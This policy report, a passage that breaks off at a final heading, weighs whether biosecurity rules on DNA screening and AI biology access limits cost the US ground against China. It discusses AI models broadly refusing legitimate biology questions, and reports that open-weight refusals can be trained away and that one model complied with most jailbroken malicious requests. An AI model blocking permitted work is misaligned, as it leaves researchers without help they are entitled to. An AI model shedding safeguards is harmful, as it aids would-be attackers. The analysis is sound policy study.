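Wang and van der Kley, in *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools*, write that GenScript, Tsingke and Sangon Biotech dominate the world market for routine orders by competing on speed, volume and price. A company that sells DNA cheaply can ship a great deal of it and still have modest revenue.

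The sources probably don't describe the same market. Zhang labels the 0.9 billion yuan as China's market, which most naturally means what customers in China spend. That would exclude GenScript's sales to American laboratories and include foreign companies' sales in Beijing. Zhang's worldwide total of about $1 billion also looks low, since Anemone Franz's estimate for the American market alone a year later is $1.60 billion. Zhang must be using a narrower definition, so the 13 percent is a rough guide at best.

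Sales matter more to the competition argument than the number of companies, because an American rule hurts American providers only if customers take their money elsewhere. The most useful figure would be how much of their competitors' business Chinese companies could take on at short notice, and the next best would be their sales abroad. The 13 percent suggests that China is far from dominating the market by value, but this is only limited reassurance, because companies that already supply routine orders cheaply and in bulk could presumably expand if customers had a reason to switch.

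For security, the number of companies matters more. If every gene-length provider outside China screened and none inside it did, coverage would be 67 percent, short of IFP's target of 80 percent. Reaching the target would take another 26 companies, or about two fifths of those in China. Some Chinese companies already screen, so fewer than 26 would need to start.

The 34 percent figure is therefore a good reason to talk to China about screening, but it is much weaker evidence that China would capture a third of the market if America tightened its rules.

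### China's own fear of falling behind

Americans worry that Chinese biotechnology will advance rapidly without safeguards, while Chinese planners are concerned about their dependence on foreign tools. Wang and van der Kley quote the first sentence of the government's five-year plan for the bioeconomy, which calls for "high-level self-reliance and strength in science and technology".

Wang and van der Kley find strengths in Chinese biotechnology. BGI can sequence a human genome for about $100 on its own machines, which has broken the American company Illumina's near-monopoly in many markets. But machines that read long stretches of DNA are still Western, and so is the underlying chemistry of DNA synthesis. Chinese laboratories join DNA fragments with enzymes from American suppliers such as New England Biolabs and Thermo Fisher because the domestic versions aren't yet as good. Chinese protein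 design software builds on American breakthroughs. Wang and van der Kley consider China weakest at the software that collects experimental results and feeds them into the next design.

Fluegel, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds a similar division in biomanufacturing, where the United States and its partners lead in high-margin products and China specializes in bulk industrial ones. Fluegel also thinks that sustained investment leaves China better placed for future uses outside healthcare, and that state support is narrowing the gap.

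Skipping DNA screening wouldn't help China with any of these weaknesses, because shipping an unscreened virus fragment doesn't improve a provider's enzymes or software. China may have commercial reasons to keep its rules loose, but it has little to gain scientifically.

China has a better reason to be wary of screening with American tools. Wang and colleagues at Tianjin argue that platforms built on US guidance also apply American export controls. The US health department's 2023 guidance has providers check customers against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of foreign people and organizations subject to trade restrictions. If a Chinese university on that list ordered the gene for a harmless industrial enzyme from a European provider using such a platform, a trade dispute unrelated to pathogens could hold up the order. Wang and colleagues see this as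 a way of enforcing American law abroad. They describe deciding which sequences are dangerous and which users are legitimate as partly a strategic contest between states.

Wang and colleagues also worry that a screening service may learn what its customers are designing. Under Chinese rules from 2024, companies can send ordinary trade and research data abroad without a security assessment, unless it includes personal information or "important data". They think it is unclear whether gene orders count as important data. They want screening to take place inside China first, with a security assessment for data that leaves the country and a procedure for customers to complain.

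They mainly recommend that China quickly build its own screening system, with its own database, software and technical standards, and take an active part in writing international standards. This might be the most realistic way to get Chinese companies to adopt screening, although it sounds nationalistic. A free tool that runs on a company's own computers would address much of the worry about data, but less of the worry about who decides which customers are legitimate. A Chinese system would also create some duplication for providers that needed a NIST-verified screener too.

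A competition argument against regulation could also be made in China. Wang and colleagues warn that rules that are too strict or introduced too quickly could hold back innovation. Zhang's survey found very low profit margins and concern about the cost of a mandate. A Chinese company lobbying against a mandate could correctly point out that Congress hasn't passed one either.

### Acting without waiting for a promise

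ChinaTalk proposes a way around this standoff through "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each country does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has. It contrasts this with "contingent" cooperation, in which each country acts only because the other has promised to, as in arms control. Contingent cooperation requires a way to verify compliance, because a country that keeps its promise while its rival cheats ends up weaker. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy whom ChinaTalk quotes, also expects domestic action to matter most for now, with light coordination but nothing like "We do X because you've promised to do it too."

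ChinaTalk argues that DNA screening is a good area for the United States and China to demonstrate cooperation, because neither government wants a pandemic to start in its own country and screening requires little from AI developers in either country. It adds that China has an extra reason to check DNA orders because so many of its AI models are open-weight. Each government would require its own DNA providers to screen orders, and could cite the other's rule as a sign of good faith.

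Under ChinaTalk's proposal, the countries would first agree on a short common baseline for which orders to screen, the minimum length, the kinds of pathogen or toxin that trigger a review and what providers need to know about customers. Modest differences would be acceptable. Officials would then exchange totals, such as how many orders their providers screen in a year, how much of the market this covers and how many orders go to a human reviewer. The proposal is intended to encourage an "arms race" in which each side tries to prove that it screens more thoroughly.

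Whether screening coverage is measured as a share of companies or a share of orders matters more than ChinaTalk suggests. Suppose that 6 of China's 66 gene-length providers screened, and that they handled 70 percent of the country's orders. China could truthfully report coverage of 9 percent or 70 percent, and a government that wanted to look good would report 70 percent. ChinaTalk notes that the share of orders is probably more accurate but that companies don't like to disclose it, while many small providers can distort the share of companies.

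### When a country should screen alone

A simple example shows when a country can act without a promise from its rival. Suppose screening costs a country 1 and is worth 3 to it, because it lowers the chance of a deliberate epidemic. If the country screens and its rival doesn't, it also loses *L* in sales and research that move to the rival. A country that doesn't screen gets 0. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio is close to an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that every £1 spent on screening in Britain would avert £3.50 of losses. Both ChinaTalk and IFP cite this estimate.

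If both countries screen, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. A country that screens alone gets 2 − *L*. With *L* = 1 it gets 1, which is more than the 0 it gets if neither screens, so it should screen whatever the rival does. With *L* = 3 it gets −1, so it should screen only if the rival does too. Both countries would still prefer that both screen, and neither would have a reason to stop once both had started, but each would need some confidence that the other was going to start.

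In the example so far, the laxer country gains nothing from its laxity. But NSCEB (2024), the US national security commission on biotechnology, warned that a gene synthesis screening mandate in one country could drive customers and providers toward countries without one, which would then gain the business. Suppose *L* = 3 and the laxer country gains all of it. Each country then does better by refusing to screen, whatever its rival does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the rival screens, and 0 rather than −1 if the rival refuses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both screened.

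| Loss from screening alone | Gain to the laxer country | If the rival screens: screen / refuse | If the rival refuses: screen / refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Always screen |
| 1 | 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Always screen |
| 3 | 0 | 2 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Screen if the rival does |
| 3 | 3 | 2 / 3 | −1 / 0 | Never screen |

ChinaTalk's proposal works in the first two rows. In the third, a credible sign that the rival has started might be enough. In the last, each side has a reason to break any promise it makes, so the countries would need the inspections and penalties that the proposal is meant to avoid.

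The United States is probably somewhere in the first two rows. Under a market-access rule, American providers would risk losing only customers in other countries. China's position looks similar. Its companies already check international orders more carefully than domestic ones, so a Chinese mandate would mostly add costs to sales inside China, where it could bind foreign sellers too. Few Chinese customers seem likely to switch to American suppliers, whose DNA is rarely cheaper. But nobody has measured *L* for either country. ChinaTalk lists NSCEB among the supporters of S. 3741, so the commission evidently doesn't regard its own warning as decisive.

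The example favours the proposal by assuming that screening is worth as much to a country acting alone as to one acting with its rival. This is doubtful, because an attacker whom American providers turn away can try a Chinese one. If screening were worth only 1.5 to a country acting alone, that country would get 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 even with *L* = 1, and it would do better to wait. IFP's model, in which the benefit rises steeply once more than half of the world's providers screen, supports this doubt. The model also provides a reason to go first, because every large market that starts screening makes it more worthwhile for the next one to do so. An American mandate could therefore improve the case for a Chinese one even without any agreement.

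It is also unclear whether Beijing would value screening at 3. The Asia Centre for Health Security rates deliberate misuse as a low to moderate concern in China, behind natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and misinformation, and finds that national strategy gives it little emphasis. ChinaTalk replies that Xi Jinping doesn't want another pandemic to come out of China. That motive is a better argument for disease surveillance and safer laboratories than for screening, because checking DNA orders would do nothing about a virus that spreads from animals and very little about most laboratory accidents. If China valued screening at only 1.2, a loss of 0.3 would be enough to deter it from acting alone.

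### What the two governments have said

After Trump and Xi held a summit in the first half of 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated that the two countries "are going to start talking" about AI safety, including how to stop terrorists from misusing AI. Wormuth, the president of NTI, reported his remark in June and called for biosecurity to be high on the agenda. In late summer, ChinaTalk predicted official talks within weeks and called for them to include DNA screening. Bessent's remark only implicitly covers biological weapons, and the specific proposals on DNA screening came from people outside government.

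By November the two presidents were publicly at odds over global AI regulation, which makes a joint rule on DNA orders unlikely for now. Their disagreement is less of an obstacle to parallel action, because neither president would have to accept the other's rules. The White House released NSTM-6 that same month, and the policy will take effect whatever China does. American diplomats could now cite the policy as evidence that their country is serious about screening, although it covers only federally funded buyers.

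China could reciprocate without appearing to follow Washington. The Tianjin proposal for an independent Chinese system already justifies screening on grounds of national security and technological self-reliance, which is probably easier to argue in Beijing than a case based on an American request.

### Orders that nobody wants to report

Even if both countries required screening, mistrust would lead each to want some assurance that the other's companies were following the rules. The obvious way to check is to order something suspicious and see whether it arrives, but Zhang's survey suggests that this wouldn't work well from outside China. A tester in Singapore would see only how a Chinese company treats its international customers, and could easily conclude that the company was following the rules. Testing how it treats domestic customers would take someone inside China, with the government's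 permission.

Information about refused customers is the most useful to share, but also the hardest. If a provider in one country refuses to sell a customer part of a dangerous virus, providers in the other would benefit from knowing. But as ChinaTalk puts it, governments don't like to advertise how many potential bioterrorists they have, and it accuses China in particular of hushing up its biosecurity mistakes. ChinaTalk suggests starting with an understanding that each country deals with its own suspicious customers privately.

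This leaves a gap for an attacker who splits an order between a company in Nanjing and one in San Francisco. S. 3741 would set up a shared system to catch split orders, but the system is unlikely to receive much data from Nanjing if the US Commerce Department runs it. ChinaTalk accepts that split orders and benchtop synthesizers may eventually require contingent cooperation, and hopes that years of parallel action would build enough trust for it. It suggests that, in the meantime, intermediaries such as IBBIS and SecureDNA, both based in Switzerland, could develop standards and host technical discussions.

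### Whether to use the Biological Weapons Convention

ChinaTalk prefers to start with the two countries alone and keep the subject out of the World Health Organization and the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans such weapons. It argues that a treaty process would revive old disputes about verification, sovereignty and inspection rights, which have put off both governments in the past. China is also reluctant to report sensitive biosecurity problems to international bodies.

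Alexanian and colleagues argue that the Biological Weapons Convention already covers screening. The convention applies to biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which would include a virus assembled from ordered DNA. Article IV obliges members to take "any necessary measures" to prevent anyone on their territory from developing or acquiring biological weapons, and Article X bars members from hampering peaceful biology. Alexanian and colleagues think screening satisfies both obligations because it separates dangerous orders from ordinary ones. Separately, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to keep such weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

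They want members to state explicitly that screening is consistent with the convention, set up a forum for sharing good practice, and align their domestic controls on synthetic DNA with their export controls. None of this calls for inspections, so ChinaTalk's objection is weaker here than it would be against a new treaty on screening. A statement would still need broad agreement among governments that find it hard to agree, and it wouldn't require companies to check orders.

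The convention's meetings can be useful without producing an agreement. IBBIS launched its map of DNA companies at one of them, in Geneva in December 2025, according to the Pandora Report (2025), a biodefence newsletter. The map covers more than 1,000 companies in 81 countries, including third-party vendors, and any delegation can use it to look up which providers in its country are known to screen. The convention is also a forum for the many countries that have DNA companies or customers but would not be part of talks between Washington and Beijing.

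The recommendation about domestic controls fits China particularly well, because Chinese law already controls exports of dangerous genetic elements. Denmark and Hungary apply their export lists to domestic transfers as well. China could do the same using the wording of its existing law, without an agreement with the United States. Chinese providers would still need a rule requiring them to screen, but they would at least have a single list for foreign and domestic orders.

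## Access limits on AI models for biology, in the United States and China

Several American AI companies limit how much their best models will help with biology, largely by choice. Scientists notice these limits more than checks on DNA orders, because the model refuses to answer or a weaker model answers instead. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can run without an account. The competition argument should therefore hold for these access limits if it holds for any safeguard.

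### How a developer withholds biological help

A developer can start by removing texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without such texts. The filtered models did about as well on unrelated tasks and resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on it. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The largest commercial models are far bigger and may be able to work out some of what they haven't read.

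A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or run a separate filter alongside it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses small AI systems called classifiers to detect restricted biology tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system passes flagged requests to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, though probably a worse one. Staff write rules on which topics to allow, build training examples from those rules and retrain the classifier on the examples. The classifier also has to withstand users who disguise what they are asking for.

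Verified access lets the developer relax these restrictions for people it has checked. Like a DNA supplier screening customers, the developer has trouble judging whether a stranger's project is legitimate.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted organizations

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was a public version of Mythos, a model the company had kept from general release, according to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. The broad block let programmers use the model sooner but mainly disadvantaged biologists.

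Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also believed the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. In its slightly more cautious safety documentation, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed the later Mythos 5.1 below that threshold, with some uncertainty, but accepted that it could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. These are all Anthropic's assessments of its own models.

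On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier that reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now answer most ordinary questions about symptoms, laboratory results and textbook biology. The system still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that processes only the request can't easily distinguish such a project from a dangerous one.

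Anthropic's current access limits date from 9 November, when it released two versions of one model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The program also gives professionals access to versions of the Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Mythos costs the same as Fable, but laboratories must complete paperwork and give up some privacy to use it.

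The loss of privacy may matter to a drug company with unpublished molecules. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is developing a system to monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure instead. Until that is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing. The page lists no such exception for life scientists.

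### What the limits cost biologists

Fable 5's launch drew a quick backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic had promoted the model partly as a tool for drug discovery. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results that the company obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus models while it was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model. Most outside scientists therefore could not have repeated the work with the same tools. OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

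In this respect, the first premise of the competition argument, that researchers notice the burden of safeguards, is much stronger for AI models than for DNA screening. It is less clear how many legitimate requests the companies refuse. Anthropic's 85 percent reduction is measured from an unpublished starting point and covers all biology-related rerouting, not only mistakes. It is also an average across very different users. A student asking about cell division probably noticed a large improvement in August, while a virologist may have noticed hardly any.

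Even a good classifier will mostly block harmless requests, because dangerous ones are so rare. If 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would block about 10,000 harmless requests. Roughly 99 of every 100 blocked requests would be harmless. Anthropic could loosen the classifier, but the classifier would then miss more of the dangerous requests. Verifying users is better because it adds information that the text of a request doesn't contain.

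How much a rerouted scientist loses also depends on the task. Anthropic reports that on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 percent. A protein designer using Opus 5.5 with looser safeguards would therefore lose very little. On a broader test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, so Fable's safeguards rarely got in the way. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7 percent on that test, so a scientist could lose considerably more if the system rerouted a whole project to a model of that level.

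These are benchmark scores, but a country's position in biotechnology depends on products. By April 2026, only a few drugs that AI had discovered or designed had reached clinical trials, and none had completed the final phase, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic itself writes that much of the work of speeding up drug development has more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks than with scientific capability. A laboratory could miss a discovery if it went a few months without the best model, but it would take a much longer delay for a country to lose its drug industry.

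### Vetting at OpenAI and restrictions at Google

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life scientists, in April 2026 for selected business customers. Axios reported that OpenAI would reserve access for organizations that do legitimate life sciences research, work to improve human health, and maintain strong security and governance controls. Since 11 September, eligible organizations anywhere in the world have been able to apply, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI also has a second scheme that gives vetted organizations access to its general-purpose models for biology. Applicants must describe their organization and what they plan to do, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

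OpenAI has also offered US federal agencies early access to its life sciences model through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). This weakens the military version of the competition argument, because a government laboratory is easy to verify and a limit on public access needn't apply to it.

Access limits are a greater worry for small companies and independent scientists than for large pharmaceutical companies. A large company can easily document its security controls, but a start-up with five employees may have no biosafety committee and nobody to fill in the forms. DNA providers have met this problem with respected laboratories that lack a formal approval process. Academic biologists had a related complaint in August, when Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* increased support for verified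 university and non-profit laboratories but restricted researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models for the time being. Anthropic was then setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled its first participants.

Researchers can also lose access that depends on a company and a government. In 2026, Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable. It later announced that the government had lifted export controls on the model and that the company had restored access for some US organizations. A laboratory that had built its work around Mythos 5 would have had a good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup.

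An older example of restricted access is AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins together with the molecules they bind. Google DeepMind published it in May 2024 without releasing the code. After scientists protested, the company released the code that November and let academics request the trained parameters for non-commercial use. Researchers at MIT and the Chinese company ByteDance soon published open models, called Boltz-1 and Protenix, that work in much the same way. Google's restrictions seem to have been mainly commercial, so the episode is only indirect evidence about safeguards, but it shows that other groups can quickly reproduce a restricted biological model once its design is public. Drug companies that couldn't use AlphaFold 3 also didn't have to rely on a Chinese replacement, because they could use Boltz-1.

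### Why safeguards on open-weight models don't last

A classifier is a separate program that runs on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it elsewhere can leave the classifier out. Refusals are part of the model itself, but they are learned behaviour, and anyone who has the parameters can change them with further training. The developer can't see this happening or close the user's account. Filtering the training data gives longer protection because the model has less dangerous knowledge to uncover, although a determined user can try to add it back.

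China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), issued by the national standards committee TC260, recommends that developers keep sensitive data about biological and other weapons out of training sets. President Trump's assertion that China has no restrictions on AI is therefore too strong. But the framework is voluntary, and its recommendation is little evidence of what any particular company has removed.

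Public comparisons suggest that Chinese safeguards were weak in 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body within NIST, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When testers sent openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The test wasn't specific to biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests for dangerous biological information, though he didn't think the model was dangerous yet. He gave no figures, and his company competes with DeepSeek.

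For an attacker who can run a model privately, its capability matters more than how often it refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release. They trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological tasks related to creating threats, and gave it a web browser. This version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and raised biological capability only marginally compared with existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

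In mid-2025, American and Chinese open-weight models seem to have been roughly level in biology, with the best closed models ahead. Every model in these tests is now out of date, so the results can't show how large the gap is today. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could provide help unavailable elsewhere, which implies that the company still saw a gap. But Anthropic was also explaining why it had restricted its product.

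### Models trained on biological data

Biological AI models, such as those that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, have far fewer safeguards than chatbots. In a 2026 count of 1,196 biological models, the research group Epoch AI reportedly found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent. Many of the others probably pose too little risk to need safeguards, so the share of the most dangerous models that have them would be a more useful figure.

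The safeguards used for chatbots don't transfer easily to biology models. A university group that trains a protein model usually publishes the parameters with its paper and has no staff to vet users or read logs. The group could host the model on a server and verify users, but somebody would have to pay for this for years after the grant ended.

Restricting data may be more practical. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists from several countries have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. Unlike refusals, this safeguard isn't lost when a developer publishes a model's parameters. But when the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viral genomes, researchers could restore part of what was missing because those genomes were public. Data controls therefore work best for new measurements that nobody has copied yet, such as those from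 experiments on how mutations change a dangerous virus.

This kind of control could affect competition between countries more than a limit on chatbots does. If American laboratories required an application for access to such measurements and Chinese laboratories published theirs, developers everywhere could train on the Chinese data. China would not pull ahead, because American developers would benefit too, but the American restriction would achieve less. If Chinese laboratories shared their data only within China, Chinese models might become better in this one area. American developers could still get the American data after passing a check, and would fall behind only if the checks were so slow or strict that legitimate projects gave up.

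### Whether refusals send scientists to Chinese models

A biologist whose question Fable won't answer has several easier options than switching to a Chinese model. The less capable Claude model answers automatically, and the biologist could also try another American chatbot or apply for verified access. Running a large open-weight model requires expensive hardware or a company to host it. But a laboratory that already has the hardware and doesn't want to send out confidential data could find an open-weight model attractive even if American companies never refused a request.

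There is little evidence on what scientists do after a model refuses their requests. Anthropic reported how much it had reduced rerouting, but not how many users gave up or went elsewhere. Users complained in June, but that doesn't show that they left. A survey of biologists whose requests were refused would help a good deal, as would usage data from companies that host Chinese models.

If scientists did switch, American AI developers would lose revenue, and American laboratories might come to depend on tools whose future versions a Chinese company controls. But the research would still take place in the United States, and open-weight models would give Chinese laboratories no advantage because they are equally available in both countries. American biologists would fall behind only if Chinese biologists had access to something better than the best open model and Americans did not. American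 biologists who pass the vetting at Anthropic or OpenAI can use those companies' best models for biology, and the rest can still use the open models.

The individual developer is more exposed to competition than the country is. When Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions in June, OpenAI already had a specialized model for selected life sciences customers. Anthropic accepted the risk of losing biologists to a domestic competitor, which suggests that at least one company will take that risk without a rule that binds the others. Anthropic loosened the filter within two months. Commercial pressure may have contributed, though Anthropic had always presented the broad filter as temporary.

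### Pointless, or only weaker

Two criticisms of access limits are hard to combine. One is that the limits deprive American scientists of valuable help, and the other is that they are pointless because an attacker can get the same help from a Chinese model. If the Chinese model is as good, American scientists can use it too, so they lose mainly convenience. If it is clearly worse, the limits deprive both scientists and attackers of some help.

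An open-weight model therefore sets a minimum level of help that everybody can get, and a domestic limit affects only help beyond that level. As open models improve, restricting a given capability provides less protection and places less of a burden on legitimate users. Verified access improves this tradeoff because it gives the additional help to scientists who pass the check and withholds it from attackers who fail. Developers should also lift restrictions on abilities that open models already have, since these restrictions mostly annoy honest users. One argument against lifting them is that an American company can catch attackers by monitoring its service, and some attackers will use whatever is convenient.

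The limit also delays wider access to these abilities. If open-weight models match the biological ability of Mythos 5.2 in November 2027, a year after its release, NSTM-6, the American screening policy for federally funded buyers, should already be fully in force. An attacker with a good design would then find it somewhat harder to order the DNA. If open models catch up in six months, they will do so before the policy is fully in force. A limit that is certain to expire can still be worthwhile, but only if somebody uses the delay to strengthen the later checks.

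### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release have good arguments that don't depend on China. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. Researchers can examine the model and repeat one another's work with the same version years later. Scientists in poorer countries don't need an American company to approve their institution. Users also don't risk a government switching the model off, as happened to customers of Mythos 5. For the large majority of biology, which has nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, these benefits come with little risk.

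The main objection to open-weight models is that nobody can undo their release. If Anthropic discovers that Fable helps with something it shouldn't, the company can change the classifier the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the old one will remain on thousands of computers. The problem could also be hard to detect, because the developer has no record of what people ask the model.

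Developers often defend an open release by comparing the model with what is already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model that barely adds to an attacker's options would achieve almost nothing. But repeated use of the same test can permit a large increase in the help available to attackers. If ten successive releases each add 5 percent, and developers approve each one because 5 percent is small, the total rises by 63 percent. American and Chinese companies could keep justifying releases by pointing to each other's latest models, without any single release looking reckless.

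A developer could prevent this by setting a fixed limit, deciding in advance not to publish the parameters of any model that gives significant help with a biological weapon, whatever its competitors have released. But a company that keeps to such a limit after others have passed it loses users without making anyone much safer. Chinese developers also have some reason to want a common limit, since an open-weight model is just as available to an attacker in China, where companies often check domestic DNA orders less carefully than foreign ones.

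## Measures aimed at the rival: companies, data and laboratories

The American government also restricts biotechnology to hold China back. Congress has told federal agencies to stop paying for work that relies on certain Chinese companies, and the White House has told them not to fund research in countries it distrusts. Officials justify both these measures and the screening of DNA orders on national security grounds, so the two are easy to confuse.

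One way to tell a safeguard against misuse from a measure against a rival is to ask whether the United States would want China to adopt it too. If China made its companies screen DNA orders, Americans would be safer because an attacker would have fewer places to buy DNA. If China told its laboratories to stop buying American enzymes, American companies would lose sales and nobody would be safer from a pathogen. Another way is to ask what the restricted party can do about the restriction. A provider that fails a screening rule can start screening, but a company blacklisted because of its owners can remain on the list even if it has the best biosecurity in the industry.

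A single policy can serve both purposes. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, stops federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, wherever they take place. It also stops funding for all life sciences research in a "country of concern". A project to make a flu virus spread more easily could lose its funding because it is dangerous, and a harmless study of rice genetics could lose its funding because of where it is done.

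### Three years to act

Much of the case for measures against China comes from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025), the commission warned that the United States had to act within three years or risk falling behind for good. A little over a year earlier, it had judged that the country was still ahead.

The commission wants to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." To speed up American innovation, it recommends at least $15 billion of federal money over five years, a coordinating office in the White House, factories where companies can try out production, and simpler rules for familiar products. To slow China down, it would prevent China from obtaining bulk biological data and bar companies that work with the health department or the national security agencies from using certain Chinese suppliers. Congress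 has since passed a version of the supplier ban.

The commission reports that Chinese spending on biopharmaceutical research rose 400-fold in a decade, or about 82 percent a year. Such growth is only possible from a very small base, so the figure is better evidence of China's low past spending than of its current spending. The commission also cites a more direct measure of what the United States stands to lose, a 2024 trade group survey in which 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for at least part of their manufacturing.

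In June 2026 the commission published *U.S. vs. China*, which compares what the two governments had done on strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. The American column is mostly bills introduced in Congress, while the Chinese column has more measures that the government has carried out or at least announced. In 2025 China announced partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants. The American programme has announced three facilities, none of which is operating yet. More clinical trials started in China than in any other country in 2024, and many American drug companies now go there for the first tests of a drug in people.

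The comparison measures progress against the commission's own recommendations, and a government could follow them all without producing better science. Some of the Chinese figures are also targets, such as the $1.5 trillion that state-backed investment funds aimed to raise. More important for the competition argument, none of the five rows lists a biosecurity safeguard as a reason for America's slow progress. The commission does complain about regulatory bottlenecks, but these delay products on their way to market and are unrelated to checking who is buying DNA.

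Not everyone agrees that the United States is losing. *Biopower* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CNAS three months before the commission's report, calls the United States the current leader and the country best placed to stay there. It also reports that China produces more than three times as much high-impact research in synthetic biology and exports about 40 percent of the world's active pharmaceutical ingredients. The commission concedes that the United States has more biotechnology patents and companies than any other country, and capital markets four times the size of China's. The two reports differ mostly in emphasis. Wang and van der Kley's finding that Chinese laboratories still rely on Western enzymes and instruments fits either account, since a country can lead in publications and bulk manufacturing while importing its best tools.

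### A ban that names no companies

President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. According to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025), agencies may not buy equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". They also may not contract with anyone who uses such a company's equipment or services to carry out the contract. The ban extends to grants and loans.

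Like NSTM-6, the screening policy, the act restricts only federally funded work. Once the ban applies, a company developing a vaccine under a federal contract and a cancer drug with private money can't use a listed company's sequencing machine for the vaccine, but it can use the same machine for the cancer drug. The act has exceptions for public health emergencies and for health care overseas, and agencies can grant temporary waivers.

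Earlier drafts named five companies (BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics), but the final act names none. The White House budget office, OMB, has until 18 December 2026 to publish the first list of companies. A company can qualify if it is already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, and OMB finds that it is involved in biotechnology. Arnold & Porter describe another route, in which OMB lists a company that a foreign adversary controls and that poses a risk to national security. The risk can come from doing joint research with the adversary's military, giving the adversary's government data on people's genes and other molecules, or collecting such data without consent.

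None of these criteria concerns whether a company screens its orders. Supporters defend the act mainly as a way to protect Americans' medical data and keep federal money away from the Chinese military. The criteria match those aims but would do little to stop a lone attacker from making a virus.

The Pentagon published a new version of its list in June 2026. Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update* (2026) names WuXi AppTec, BGI Group and seven of its affiliates, MGI Tech, Novogene and Origincell. Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* also names Complete Genomics. BGI and MGI look the most exposed because some of their companies were already on the Pentagon's list when the act became law. The act generally lets agencies keep existing contracts for five years, but Greenberg Traurig writes that this protection doesn't cover companies that were on the list at that point.

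If officials use all the time the act gives them, the ban will begin in August or September 2028, months after the commission's three years run out in April.

### WuXi AppTec and the 5.32 percent

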